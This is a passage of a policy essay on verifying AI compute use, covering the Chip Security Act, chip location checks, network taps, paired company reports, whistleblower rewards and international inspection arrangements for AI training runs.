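
### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

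Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill before the measure can become law, and it has passed one every year for half a century.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said it could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this and notes that Nvidia's representatives never put it in writing and that the company didn't respond to questions.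 Less than three weeks later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for newer chips.

How much the act reduces the need for trust depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. The draft allows signals from the chips, inspections of data centres or statements by companies. If the department accepts a company's statement that its chips are still in place, it will rely on the intermediary's word, much as it does now.

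*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House committee passed. That version calls for "periodic" inspections, and Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. The department would have up to a year to impose the first mechanisms, until two years after enactment to assess better ones, and another two years to require them. If the act becomes law this month, basic checks may not begin until December 2027, and stronger ones might not begin until about the end of 2030. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but it would not have to. Without such a record, a location check may reveal little about missing chips.

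Infobae points out that the act would only show where chips are and wouldn't let anyone switch off a smuggled one. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a chip to verify its licence before connecting. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a similar idea, offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence. Whoever issues the licences would have power over every data centre that uses the chips, so a corrupt or careless issuer could do far more damage than an intermediary that only keeps records.

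### Monitoring the network between chips

A regulator could learn what the chips are doing by attaching monitoring devices outside them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would intercept the data passing between chips. If a developer claimed to have trained one model with particular code, a secure computer could check whether the traffic was consistent with that claim, ideally without revealing the model or data to the inspectors. Separate sensors could measure power use.

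The provider's own network measurements are available today, but the provider controls them. With an independent tap, the regulator has to trust the tap's manufacturer, whoever installed it and the computer that analyses the results. The regulator also has to make sure that no connection to the chips bypasses the tap.

This technology is further from use than location checks. Some taps could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes developing suitable taps and finding a way to prove from the taps' data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

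### Two reports from different companies

Comparing reports needs no new hardware. A developer and its provider could each report a large training run directly to the regulator, or an exporter and a data centre could each report the same delivery. The regulator must then trust that the two companies haven't agreed on a false figure. It can make such an agreement harder by banning contracts that let one company see or approve the other's report before it is submitted.

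The method is ready, but few laws require reports from both developers and cloud providers. Some developers have to report to governments, while American cloud providers have no general duty to report those developers' training runs.

When two companies have agreed to mislead the regulator, an employee can still tell it what happened. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected for export violations they exposed. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting site within 120 days and begin investigating credible reports within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. On a $328 million fine, twice the value of the 90-day cloud contract in the earlier example, a whistleblower would receive about $33 million to $98 million. But the reward covers only illegal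 exports, so someone who knew only that a provider had hidden a domestic training run would get nothing.

### Intermediaries among six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues asked how countries could verify an agreement on AI even if one of them was determined to cheat. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and limited the question to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

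- security features built into the chips;
- network taps;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Each of the six layers, if fully developed, could provide evidence of compliance without the others. Licensed intermediaries aren't one of the layers, but they hold many of the records the layers would test, own the buildings where the taps and sensors would go, and employ some of the people investigators would interview.

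Baker and colleagues divide the job of verification into four parts, and intermediaries can help with each to a different extent.

| What has to be verified | What an intermediary could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models were trained and used as claimed | Chip-hours and estimates of total operations | Proof of which code and data the developer used |
| Those models have the required properties, such as passing a safety test | A secure place to run the test | Confidence that the test covers the right model and risk |
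| Known data centres have no undeclared work | Usage by customer, to compare with power use | Work that the operator itself has hidden |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre | Sales and delivery records | Smuggled chips and chips from manufacturers outside the scheme |

Cloud providers are most useful for accounting for known data centres, and exporters can help find hidden ones. Neither can do much to verify a safety test, although safety testing may be the agreement's main purpose.

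The layers that rely on people could begin soonest, since whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, intermediaries' records could give investigators specific figures to ask about. For example, if an engineer said a cluster was idle in March, investigators could ask why its electricity bill for that month showed heavy use.

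### When the intermediary answers to a rival government

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^27 operations without telling the other. Microsoft reports to Washington, Alibaba reports to Beijing, and the two governments exchange their figures. A domestic regulator usually wants accurate reports, but under this agreement a government may itself want to hide a run from the other. It can order the provider to leave the run out of its report and revoke the provider's licence if it refuses, which is the same penalty that is supposed to enforce accurate reporting at home.

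Both governments have legal means of doing this. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to help with intelligence work and keep it secret. American surveillance law lets the government order communications companies to assist it in secret. A military training run could also be part of a classified contract. A government can also force a provider to disclose too much, and may demand any foreign customers' records the provider holds for economic or military advantage.

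If a company from one side designed the chip, the other side would still have to trust that company before relying on the chip's signed measurements. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The US government would be at least as suspicious of measurements signed by a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues therefore see an advantage in external devices that both sides can inspect before installation, though these are not yet ready.

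The best argument for national licensing, in which each country supervises its own providers, is that it can start without a treaty. A country can require customer checks and usage records now, for its own purposes. If it later joins an agreement, inspectors will have several years of records to compare with electricity bills, chip deliveries and staff accounts. A government that started hiding training runs would have to keep all of these sources consistent with one another. But on their own, the reports give a rival little more assurance than the government's word.

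Under mutual recognition, each country accepts checks done by the other's licensed firms. This would work best among allies, where it could close a gap in national registers. If a developer split a training run between Virginia, Norway and Singapore, and the three governments recognised each other's providers and shared their data, there would be one combined record of the run, and the providers would not need three licences.

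Relying on a foreign regulator can go wrong even between allies. European regulators relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American agency had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European agency did its own review before it let the aircraft return to service. A country that recognises another's licences has to trust both the foreign regulator and every firm that regulator trusts, which the United States and China are unlikely to accept for the models they fear most.

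A jointly appointed body would make it harder for either government to conceal something alone. Brazil and Argentina have had a joint agency to account for their nuclear material since 1991, and each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. A similar body for compute could hold both countries' registers and control the monitoring devices, so that altering a record would require help from the other side's staff. But Brazil and Argentina had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them too. Between more hostile countries, the staff could deadlock over what counts as a violation, and a host government could still refuse them entry.

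Direct inspection probably does the most to reduce the need to trust intermediaries, because each government relies on people it has chosen itself. The United States and Russia did this under the New START nuclear treaty, which let each side inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Those visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. AI inspectors could count chips, read meters and install approved sensors. They would find it harder to check a training run that had already ended, and the host would worry that they might steal a model or learn how it was made.

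Eighteen visits a year could cover a large share of the biggest known data centres, but inspectors would need export records, intelligence or a whistleblower to find sites they don't know about. Even then, the host could refuse to let them in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation.
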